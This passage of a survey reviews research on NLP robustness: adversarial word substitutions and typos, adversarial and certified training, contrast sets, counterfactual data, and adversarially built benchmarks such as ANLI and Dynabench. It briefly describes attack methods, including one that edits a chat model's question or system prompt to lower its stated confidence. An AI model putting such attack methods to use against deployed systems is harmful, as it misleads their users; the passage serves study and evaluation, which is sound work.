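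Checking every pair by hand would be slow, so Michel and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgments of similarity. The chrF score, which compares runs of characters, matched the human judgments significantly better than BLEU did.

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked machine translation systems with more demanding goals, such as changing every word of the output or making a chosen keyword appear. They concluded that such systems are inherently harder to fool than the classifiers researchers usually attacked. Belinkov and Bisk's low scores do not contradict this, because their tests damaged a large share of the words and counted any loss of quality.

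### Defending against misspellings and substitutions

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a separate model in front of the classifier to work out which words the writer intended. They trained it on words with random insertions, deletions, swaps and keyboard errors. A single character edit, chosen to do the most harm, reduced the accuracy of an undefended BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adding the word-recognition model raised accuracy under attack to 75%, more than off-the-shelf spell-checkers or retraining on misspelled examples did. More accurate word recognition did not always make the classifier more robust. This kind of defence also offers little protection against TextFooler, because its substitutes are correctly spelled.

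*Adversarial training* adds attacked examples, with their original labels, to the training data. The evidence for it is inconsistent:

- Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 attacked reviews. The retrained network classified nearly all of those correctly but was no harder to attack on new reviews.
- Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.
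- Li and colleagues raised it from 7.9% to 23.1% on MultiNLI, while accuracy on unedited items fell by half a point.
- Morris and colleagues found no significant change on short film reviews, whichever version of TextFooler supplied the examples.
- Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced HotFlip's success on the news classifier from 98% to 69%, and the error rate on clean text also fell, from 8.3% to 7.7%.

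HotFlip is fast enough to create new attacks against the current model throughout training, which may explain the better result. A fixed collection of attacks covers very few of the possible edits. If ten words in a text have four substitutes each, there are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, versions of that text.

### A guarantee over every allowed substitution

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) set out to prove that no combination of allowed substitutions could change a model's answer. The median IMDB review has 10³¹ versions under their rules, far too many to test. They used *interval bound propagation*, which avoids listing the versions by calculating, one layer at a time, the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take.

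Take the two-word review "Great fun". "Great" may become "good" or "fine", and "fun" may become "amusing" or "lively", which makes nine versions. Suppose a tiny network represents each word by one number and labels the review favourable if the final score is above zero:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| First word, a | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Second word, b | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hidden value h₁ = a + b | 1.5 | 3.5 |
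| Hidden value h₂ = a − b | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Score = h₁ − 0.5 × h₂ | 0.75 | 3.75 |

The lowest possible score combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Because this is above zero, all nine versions must be favourable, and there is no need to test them individually.

The bound is conservative because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires a to be 1.0, with the highest h₂, which requires a to be 2.0, and the same review cannot have both values. The true minimum is 1.25. If the network required a score above 1, every version would pass, but the method could not prove it. In a deep network, this gap can grow from layer to layer.

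Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep the bounds tight. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the original text. They minimised a weighted sum of that loss and the upper bound on the loss over all allowed versions:

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case bound

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1 and increases gradually during training. On adversarially chosen substitutions, the resulting models scored 75% on IMDB, compared with 8% after normal training and 35% after training on randomly substituted words. On SNLI, where the texts are short, the figures were 75%, 41% and 71%, so training on random substitutions came close.

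The guarantee restricts which models researchers can use. Jia and colleagues worked with small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds became too loose to be useful with BERT, so the method excludes some of the more accurate models of the time. Training for the worst case can also lower accuracy on ordinary text, because the model has to satisfy the bound as well as fit the data.

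*SAFER* (2020) offers a certificate that works with any classifier. It averages the classifier's predictions over many random synonym substitutions and calculates how far an attacker could shift that average. In the 2022 comparison, SAFER added some robustness, but its accuracy on unedited text fell from 96% to 82%. The method introduced in that comparison certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews, 7.2 points more than the next best method.

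These guarantees cover only the substitutions on a given list. If the list contains poor synonyms, a certified model must keep its answer even when a substitution changes the meaning, which would make it overstable.

### Typos and synonyms in large language models

Recent studies use errors closer to everyday typing than Belinkov and Bisk's. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduces a program that imitates slips on each language's keyboard layout. The paper tests 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with and without training to follow instructions. Typos noticeably lowered performance in both small and large models, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make the models more robust. Because all the models tested are open, the results may not apply to the strongest proprietary systems.

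There is less evidence on synonyms. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which larger models were more robust to some edits, but obscure synonyms and paraphrases often made models fail. Obscure wording can confuse people too, so these failures raise the same doubt as TextFooler's about whether the substitutions keep the meaning.

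TextFooler needs a probability for each label, which a chat model may not provide. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler's search by asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, then keeping the substitutions that lower that confidence most. The attack can edit the user's question, the worked examples or the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

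*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) still uses HotFlip's estimate, to shortlist the 50 replacements at each position that should most increase a language model's loss. For every replacement the attack makes, the study also tries a random token in the same position, to separate the effect of choosing the worst token from the effect of changing the text at all. The replacements need not be synonyms, so a large change in the output is not necessarily a mistake by the model.

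## What do small edits that change the correct answer show?

TextFooler and similar attacks make edits that should not change the correct label. Researchers can also make a small edit that does change the correct label and see whether the model changes its answer. If it doesn't, the model is overstable. Because the edit leaves most of the text intact, most of the accidental cues remain, and a model that relies on them gives the same answer before and after the edit.

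In the restaurant reviews described earlier, a researcher might change "The soup was delicious!" to "The soup was disgusting!" The program that uses only punctuation labels both reviews favourable and gets the second one wrong. The researcher did not have to suspect punctuation beforehand, whereas the makers of a challenge set such as HANS must first state the rule they want to test.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that the creators of every new dataset make contrast sets from a sample of its test items. A *contrast set* consists of a test item and slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. In NLVR2, for example, a system judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs. The researchers changed "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs", or kept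 the sentence and replaced one of the photographs.

### A picture in two dimensions

We can picture every possible review as a point on a sheet of paper, with similar reviews close together. The correct labels divide the sheet into a favourable and an unfavourable region, with a winding border between them. Crowd workers write in similar ways, so their reviews cover only some parts of the sheet, and within those parts a straight line may separate the two labels almost perfectly. A random split takes its test reviews from the same parts, so a model that has learned the straight line scores well.

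Suppose we draw a small circle around one test point near the winding border and label a few more points inside it. Some of them lie across the true border from the test point but on the same side of the straight line, so the model gets them wrong.

Gardner and colleagues call the test item at the centre the pivot, x. They define the correct local decision boundary around it as

{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}

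Here x′ is any input, y′ is its correct label, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the radius of the circle. The "boundary" is the collection of all inputs inside the circle, each with its correct label, rather than a line. This definition suits text because sentences are discrete. A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the pivot's label.

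In practice, Gardner and colleagues did not calculate d or fix a value for ε. They relied on experts to judge which edits were small, so two teams could disagree considerably about which edits to the same item qualify. A wrong answer shows that the model's boundary is misplaced near the pivot, but a perfect score doesn't show that the boundary is correct there, because nobody can label every possible small edit.

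### Getting every member right

*Contrast consistency* is the share of contrast sets on which a model gets every item right, including the original. It is usually lower than accuracy simply because one error fails the whole set. Suppose each set has four items and a model is 90% accurate on each of them. If its errors are independent, it gets all four right 0.9⁴ = 65.6% of the time, so we could predict a consistency of about 66% from the error rate alone. With the same accuracy, consistency could be as low as 60%, if no set contains more than one error, or as high as 90%, if the model gets every item wrong in a tenth of the sets and every item right in the rest.

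Consistency should therefore be compared with what accuracy alone predicts. When the two items in each pair have opposite labels, a model that ignores the edit gets exactly one item right in every pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. A model that guesses at random between the two labels also has an accuracy of 50% on average, but its consistency is 25% because it gets both items right in a quarter of the pairs.

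### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets. The editors were NLP researchers who knew the data well, in most cases the original authors. For each dataset they tested a model at or near the best performance of the time, trained on the original data:

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency | Minutes per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
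| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 0.5–2 |
| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is favourable | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 7 |
| MATRES | Put two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 4 |
| UD English | Attach a prepositional phrase to the right word | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 10–15 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 3 |
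| DROP | Count and calculate from a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 3 |
| ROPES | Apply a causal rule to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 4 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 3 |
| MC-TACO | Judge how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 1 |

The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO, and accuracy for the rest. Most of the labour figures are the hours spent divided by the number of edits. At one to three minutes per edit, 1,000 edits take 17 to 50 hours, which is little work compared with building a dataset. Parsing took longest because few sentences could be edited naturally, and the annotator then had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

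Every model lost accuracy on the edited items, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers who had not written them took the test themselves on four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb (the models lost 9.6), 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (4.6), 3.0 on ROPES (15.2) and 6.8 on Quoref (15.1). Extra difficulty may therefore account for a good part of the models' drop on Quoref but very little of it on IMDb. There are no human scores for the other six datasets, which include DROP and MC-TACO, where the models lost the most accuracy.

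Some of the DROP edits added steps to the question, although Gardner and colleagues advise that a contrast set should not introduce new challenges. The added steps do not explain the fall in the model's score. In a sample of 100 edits, the model scored 67.5 on questions with added steps, 53.2 where the edit reversed a meaning (such as "shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3 where it changed the order of events.

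If a model's errors on the original and edited examples were independent, its consistency would equal the product of its accuracies on the two sets. Gardner and colleagues did not make this comparison. On IMDb, the product is 0.938 × 0.842 = 79.0%, and the model's consistency was 77.8%. On PERSPECTRUM, the product is 77.4%, and consistency was 78.8%. For these two datasets, consistency adds little information beyond the accuracies.

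In the parsing test, small edits change which word a phrase attaches to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" attaches to "talks". If it becomes "with great urgency", it attaches to "demanded". The parser got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs, whereas independent errors would give about 30%. If each pair tests one attachment, it got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of pairs. With only two plausible attachments, it must usually have given the same answer to both sentences. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser favored one attachment for each combination of words, such as "demanded talks with", and largely ignored what followed. A parser of this design had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, where such ambiguities are too rare to affect the score much.

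### Paying people to reverse the label

Such edits can also serve as training data. *Counterfactually augmented data* pairs training examples with versions that people have minimally edited to flip the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, based the method on a causal idea. A film's genre may predict whether a review is favourable, but changing the genre would not in itself make the review favourable, so the link is spurious. People who change only what is needed to flip the label should therefore leave features like genre unchanged.

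Kaushik and colleagues gave crowd workers film reviews from IMDb and asked them to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. Workers received 65 cents per revision and took about five minutes per review in pilot studies. Some replaced adjectives or added sarcastic quotation marks, and one changed a rating from three stars to eight. The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2%.

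They then trained several kinds of model on the original reviews, the revised ones or both. The table gives accuracy on original and revised test reviews, in that order:

| Training reviews | Linear classifier | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
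| 1,700 of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

A linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones. One trained on revised reviews did almost as badly on the originals, so the revised reviews have regularities of their own and are not simply a cleaner version of the originals. BERT could tell the two kinds apart 77% of the time. Its accuracy fell much less than the linear classifier's, whichever kind it was trained on, which Kaushik and colleagues attribute to its pretraining on a larger body of text.

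Training on both original and edited reviews worked because it balanced the words that editors had left alone. In the original reviews, "horror" was associated with unfavourable labels and "romantic" with favourable ones. Once each review also appeared in an edited version with the opposite label, these words no longer predicted the label, and the linear classifier stopped relying on them. BERT also improved on text from other sources. It scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on both kinds, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews, and gained about four points each on Twitter posts and Yelp reviews.

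For NLI, workers wrote two new premises and two new hypotheses for each SNLI item, one for each of the other two labels. Three other workers then checked each pair. These are BERT's accuracies:

| Training pairs | Original items | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 3,300 with revised hypotheses | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
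| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Revised premises are the harder test because any cue in the unchanged hypothesis now points to the wrong answer. Even training on almost all of SNLI raised BERT's score on them to only 54.3%. A network that saw only the hypotheses, trained on 8,300 original items, scored 60.2% on original items but 20.5% on items with revised premises, well below chance. When it was retrained on a mixture of original and revised pairs, its score on original items fell to 44.0%, so the edits had made the hypothesis alone much less predictive of the answer.

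### Does training on the edits help elsewhere?

Kaushik and colleagues tested their NLI models only on SNLI and its revisions. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same 8,300 pairs and tested it on MultiNLI. It did no better than when trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, but it did better than when trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone, so the edits had some value as extra data.

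On Naik and colleagues' negation test, training on the edits gave a lower score than either alternative. Huang and colleagues also found that the edited data was less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. Variety is lower because each edit repeats most of an existing sentence. Huang and colleagues still recommended such edits for testing.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. For example, a premise might describe a woman whose two children are eating pizza, with the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." To create a contradiction, an editor might change "eating" to "drinking". Every other word then occurs once with each label, so a simple classifier learns to look only at the verb. It will then miss the contradiction when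 another editor changes "two" to "three". The balancing that removed "horror" as a cue for film reviews also removes "two", even though the number matters here.

Joshi and He prove that, in a linear model, training with a few kinds of edit can be worse than training with none. Their model has spurious features and two groups of genuine ones, and editors change only one of the genuine groups. A feature's strength is how far its average shifts with the label. The squared strengths of the genuine features add up to 1, as do those of the spurious features. If the edited group accounts for less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77, of the genuine total, training with the edits gives a larger error than training without them once the spurious features stop predicting the label.

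To test the idea on real data, they sorted the edits by kind and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one kind at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples:

| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75% | 75% | 69% |
| Word replaced | 80% | 69% | 66% |
| Words inserted | 68% | 79% | 55% |
| Phrase replaced | 77% | 76% | 67% |

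Training on examples edited by word replacement or insertion improved accuracy on the same kind of edit but lowered it on other kinds. Training on examples with whole phrases replaced, a much broader category, lowered accuracy on other kinds less. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on every kind of edit.

Joshi and He found that accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they included more kinds of edit in the training data, with the number of examples held constant. Training on the edited data worked better than training on ordinary SNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. BERT scored about the same with and without the edits (60.2% and 59.7%), but RoBERTa, which is better pretrained, scored lower with them (70.0%) than without (73.8%).

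The editors also repeated habits seen in SNLI. Hypotheses containing a negation were contradictions even more often after editing than before, which would explain the poor results on the negation test.

Both negative results for NLI come from the same set of edits, collected by Kaushik and colleagues, so they are stronger evidence against those edits than against small edits in general. Cost also matters. Joshi and He cite a 2020 study by Khashabi and colleagues in which edited questions helped reading comprehension only if they were much cheaper to produce than new ones. They also cite another study from that year, which found that the cost per example was similar.

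### Letting a model write the edits

A program might produce more varied edits at a lower cost. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user can choose one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, insertion or swapping two phrases, and mark where it should go. The program might turn "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". Wu and colleagues point out that a human editor could easily miss the second edit.

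Polyjuice doesn't know whether its edit changes the label. Crowd workers therefore labelled the results, which took about 70% less effort than writing edits from scratch. Between 40% and 63% of the edits, depending on the task, had kept the original label, and Wu and colleagues removed these to obtain contrast sets:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency | Expected from independent errors |
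|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8% | 84.9% | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| NLI | 91.6% | 72.3% | 56.4% | 66.2% |
| Duplicate questions | 87.5% | 75.3% | 61.1% | 65.9% |

The last column is the product of the two accuracies. Consistency is lower than this product on all three tasks, most clearly on NLI, as we would expect if the models sometimes kept their answer when they should have changed it.

In a pilot study on NLI and duplicate questions, training on random Polyjuice edits helped no more than training on the same amount of ordinary data. Wu and colleagues then targeted chosen patterns, for instance by changing "beneath him" to "next to him", and on NLI the targeted edits worked at least as well as edits that people had written from scratch. Small edits may not be the best kind for training, however. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, generated looser rewrites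 of film reviews, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than the human edits did.

Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could reliably edit an item to change its correct answer, because in most cases it would already need to be able to do the task. Large language models come closer to meeting that condition, and researchers now ask them to make the edits. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) prompted models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o without examples. In one version, the model first lists the words responsible for a label and then changes as few of them as possible. The paper uses "contrast sets" for rewrites that keep the label, so its results on those do not measure contrast consistency in the sense used here.

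*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes 3,000 SNLI hypotheses edited by Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 for each of the six possible changes of label. People reviewed only a tenth of them. The rest carry the label requested in the prompt, whether or not the edit achieved it. If one edit in ten had failed, a perfect model would score 90%. People labelled every Polyjuice item, so a failed edit wasted some effort but did not distort the test.

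### Do researchers choose edits that they expect models to fail?

An expert who writes contrast sets knows what current models find difficult, and could produce a large drop in accuracy by choosing edits that target those difficulties. Gardner and colleagues reply that they wrote their edits without a model in the loop, to avoid tailoring them to one model's weaknesses. They advise dataset authors to list the phenomena the dataset should cover, edit items accordingly, and publish the contrast set with the dataset, before anyone has built models for it. They concede that sets written later "may be biased by existing models", and all ten of theirs were written later. They also consider it acceptable to try a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena deserve attention.

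The film reviews allow a rough comparison of expert and crowd-worker edits, because Gardner and colleagues re-edited reviews that crowd workers had already revised for Kaushik and colleagues. When BERT was trained on 19,000 original reviews, its accuracy fell from 93.2% on original reviews to 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits. In a similar set-up, it fell from 93.8% to 84.2% on the experts' edits, about twice as far. The experts may have chosen harder edits, or the crowd workers may have made more obvious ones.

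But experts' choice of edits can't be the main cause of such drops. A program generated the Polyjuice edits, and Wu and colleagues selected them for variety without looking at any model's answers. Accuracy still fell by 9 to 19 points, although mistakes in the crowd workers' labels may account for part of this. The size of a drop does depend on which edits the authors include, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong in ordinary use.

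## Does writing test items to fool the current model make a better test?

Gardner and colleagues wrote their contrast sets without using models. Other researchers chose items for their datasets based on a current model's mistakes. They hoped such tests would stay difficult for longer than GLUE had.

Researchers can build a test around a model's mistakes in two ways. In *adversarial data collection*, a person writes an item, sees the model's answer immediately, and keeps trying until the model is wrong. Other people then confirm the label. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a chat model, works similarly. In *adversarial filtering*, researchers first produce a large pool of items, and an algorithm then removes or replaces those that are easy for a chosen model. Only the first method lets writers learn from the model's answers and try something new, because filtering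 happens after the items are written.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The best-known dataset built through adversarial data collection is ANLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial NLI*. Crowd workers received a short passage as the premise, together with a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt they saw the probability the model assigned to each label. They stopped when the model was wrong, or after five attempts (ten from the second round on). One passage reports that a biker is in hospital after colliding with a lamppost. A worker asked for an entailed sentence wrote "The lamppost was stationary", and the model classified it as neutral.

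Two other workers then labelled each item that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. The test sets contain only items on which at least two of these checkers agreed with the writer. After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new data to the training set and trained the model that workers would attack next:

| Round | Passages | Model attacked | Training items | Test items | Confirmed errors |
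|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia | BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | Wikipedia | RoBERTa, with round 1 and a fact-checking dataset added | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions | RoBERTa, with round 2 added | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

In rounds 2 and 3, writers tried to fool one of several versions of RoBERTa, picked at random each turn so that they could not exploit the quirks of a single version.

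The last column is the share of all collected examples that the model got wrong and the checkers confirmed. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9% in round 3, so the models did become harder to fool. Workers also needed more attempts per passage, averaging 3.4 in round 1 and 6.4 in round 2, but this is weaker evidence because the limit on attempts had doubled. Most of the training items never fooled a model, and Nie and colleagues left these out of the test sets.

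These are accuracies on the three test sets, where guessing scores 33%, and on MultiNLI's matched half:

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (attacked in round 1) | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa (attacked in round 2) | The same, fact-checking data, round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
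| RoBERTa (attacked in round 3) | The same, round 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| BERT | All of the above, round 3 | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa | All of the above, round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

BERT's score of zero doesn't measure its ability, because the round 1 test set contains only items that this copy of BERT got wrong. RoBERTa, with the same training data, solved almost half of them. BERT does better than RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3, which workers wrote to fool RoBERTa, although it scores four points lower on MultiNLI. Even when both models are trained on all the data, RoBERTa leads BERT by five points on MultiNLI but by less than one point on rounds 2 and 3. Part of the difficulty therefore depends on which model the workers were trying to fool. The rest is more general, since BERT also scored below chance on the items written against RoBERTa.

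ANLI's hypotheses lack the old cues but contain some new ones. RoBERTa trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI's three rounds, no better than guessing. When the training data also included ANLI's own hypotheses, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. Giving the model the premises as well added only about two points on rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues take this small gap as a sign of how hard the items are, but it also means that a model can get most of its score on those rounds without the premise.

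ANLI was useful as training data. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same amount of ANLI, RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out round 1 items rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and its MultiNLI score did not get worse. Adding ANLI also raised RoBERTa's accuracy on Naik and colleagues' number test from 62.1% to 80.6%. Writers had used numbers to fool the model in 38% of a sample from round 1 and 32% of one from round 2. RoBERTa's scores on the word-overlap and negation tests hardly changed.

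### Questions written against three models

ANLI changed the model, the passages and the training data from round to round, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of using a stronger model. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) held the task constant. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. If the model's answer overlapped with the worker's by an F1 score of more than 40, it counted as correct and the worker tried again. The researchers collected 12,000 questions this way against each of three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

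Workers beat BiDAF 59% of the time, BERT 47% and RoBERTa 44%. The questions also became harder for people, whose F1 was 78.5 on those written against BiDAF and 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa, even though Bartolo and colleagues had removed test questions that none of three other workers could answer.

They then retrained each model on the same data with new random seeds. By design, the original models matched none of the reference answers exactly, but the retrained BERT models matched 19% and the retrained RoBERTa models 16%. Some of the questions had therefore fooled the original models only because of chance effects in a single training run.

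The next table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa after training on 10,000 questions from one source:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

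RoBERTa did almost as well on questions written to fool it when trained on questions written against the much weaker BiDAF as when trained on questions written against RoBERTa itself. Such data can therefore stay useful for training after the model it was written against is obsolete, but it loses its value as a test sooner. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the questions written against BiDAF, close to the human score of 78.5.

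The first column shows that RoBERTa scored lower on ordinary SQuAD questions when its training questions had been written to fool a stronger model. Adding the full SQuAD training set to the training data eliminated this drop.

### Dynabench, a test that keeps changing

If a test becomes outdated as models improve, researchers can keep writing new items. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a web platform for this, with four initial tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. The inference task continued from ANLI's three rounds, and the question-answering task continued from the questions of Bartolo and colleagues.

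The platform let the researchers vary how people write. For sentiment, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than workers who wrote from scratch. For hate speech, the researchers hired and trained analysts, who tried to fool a RoBERTa model over four rounds, with the model retrained between rounds. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models tested in the HateCheck paper. This is better evidence of progress than a falling error rate on the platform, because HateCheck wasn't written for these rounds.

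A benchmark that keeps changing makes results hard to compare across years. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine translation researchers have long dealt with this, because their annual competition uses new test data. They advise researchers to report scores on every past round and on good static tests, in case models forget what they learned from earlier rounds. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service to which researchers submit the model itself instead of a self-reported score. *Dynatask* (2022) introduced a framework for creating new tasks on the platform.

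Cost is another objection. An item with a confirmed label cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for ANLI, and the price is likely to rise as models become harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues are betting that each item will be worth more and the dataset will last longer.

### How filtering works

Filtering avoids the need for people to write items against a model. SWAG, a sentence-completion dataset, used it to choose wrong answers from a text generator's output. BERT still solved SWAG easily, because filtering removes only the wrong answers that the filtering model can detect. HellaSwag, a 2019 successor from the same group, used better-performing models as filters. This made the test harder, but filtering still removed only what those models could detect.

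WinoGrande (2020) is a large collection of pronoun puzzles in the style of the older Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical puzzle, a system would have to decide what "it" refers to in "The bottle did not fit in the bag because it was too big". Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. A new algorithm, AFLite, filtered the collection by dropping whole items. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes its steps.

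A pretrained model, fine-tuned on a separate sample, first turns each item into a list of numbers. AFLite then splits the items at random many times. For each split, it trains a small, weak classifier on one part and has it predict the labels of the other. An item's *predictability score* is the share of these predictions that are right:

score(i) = correct predictions for item i / all predictions for item i

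Suppose that six items are left and that each has received ten predictions. AFLite may remove up to two items per pass, and only items with a score of at least 0.75:

| Item | Correct predictions | Score | Result of this pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | Removed |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | Removed |
| C | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | Stays, because two have already gone |
| D | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | Stays |
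| E | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | Stays |
| F | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | Stays |

On the next pass, the classifiers train without A and B. If C was predictable only because it shared a cue with them, its score may now fall to 0.6. No item then reaches the threshold, so the procedure stops with four items left. Removing a few items at a time lets AFLite break up a pattern without deleting every item that contains it.

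Item F survives every pass. It may be a good example of difficult inference, or it may be mislabeled, and the algorithm can't distinguish between the two.

### What filtering does to a comparison between models

Phang and colleagues tested how much the choice of filtering model matters. They used each of 18 pretrained models to filter the evaluation items of four datasets, then scored fine-tuned versions of all 18 on every filtered set. Two of the datasets were SNLI and MultiNLI, and the other two were multiple-choice tests of common sense.

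Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also changed with the filter, most of all on SNLI and MultiNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that part of this is chance, because a few lucky answers can reorder models that all score between 35% and 45%. Whether or not chance is the cause, a test with scores this close together is a poor basis for ranking models.

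They also found that when the filter and the evaluated model came from the same pretrained network, the evaluated model usually dropped several places and never rose, a pattern that luck doesn't explain. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same penalty in ANLI. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, most models scored around chance on rounds 2 and 3, but the large RoBERTa, which the item writers had tried to fool, scored clearly below chance. They consider this evidence limited because few adversarially written datasets exist.

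Five people had labelled each evaluation item in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the stronger the filter, the less they had agreed on the items that remained. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether the disputed items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

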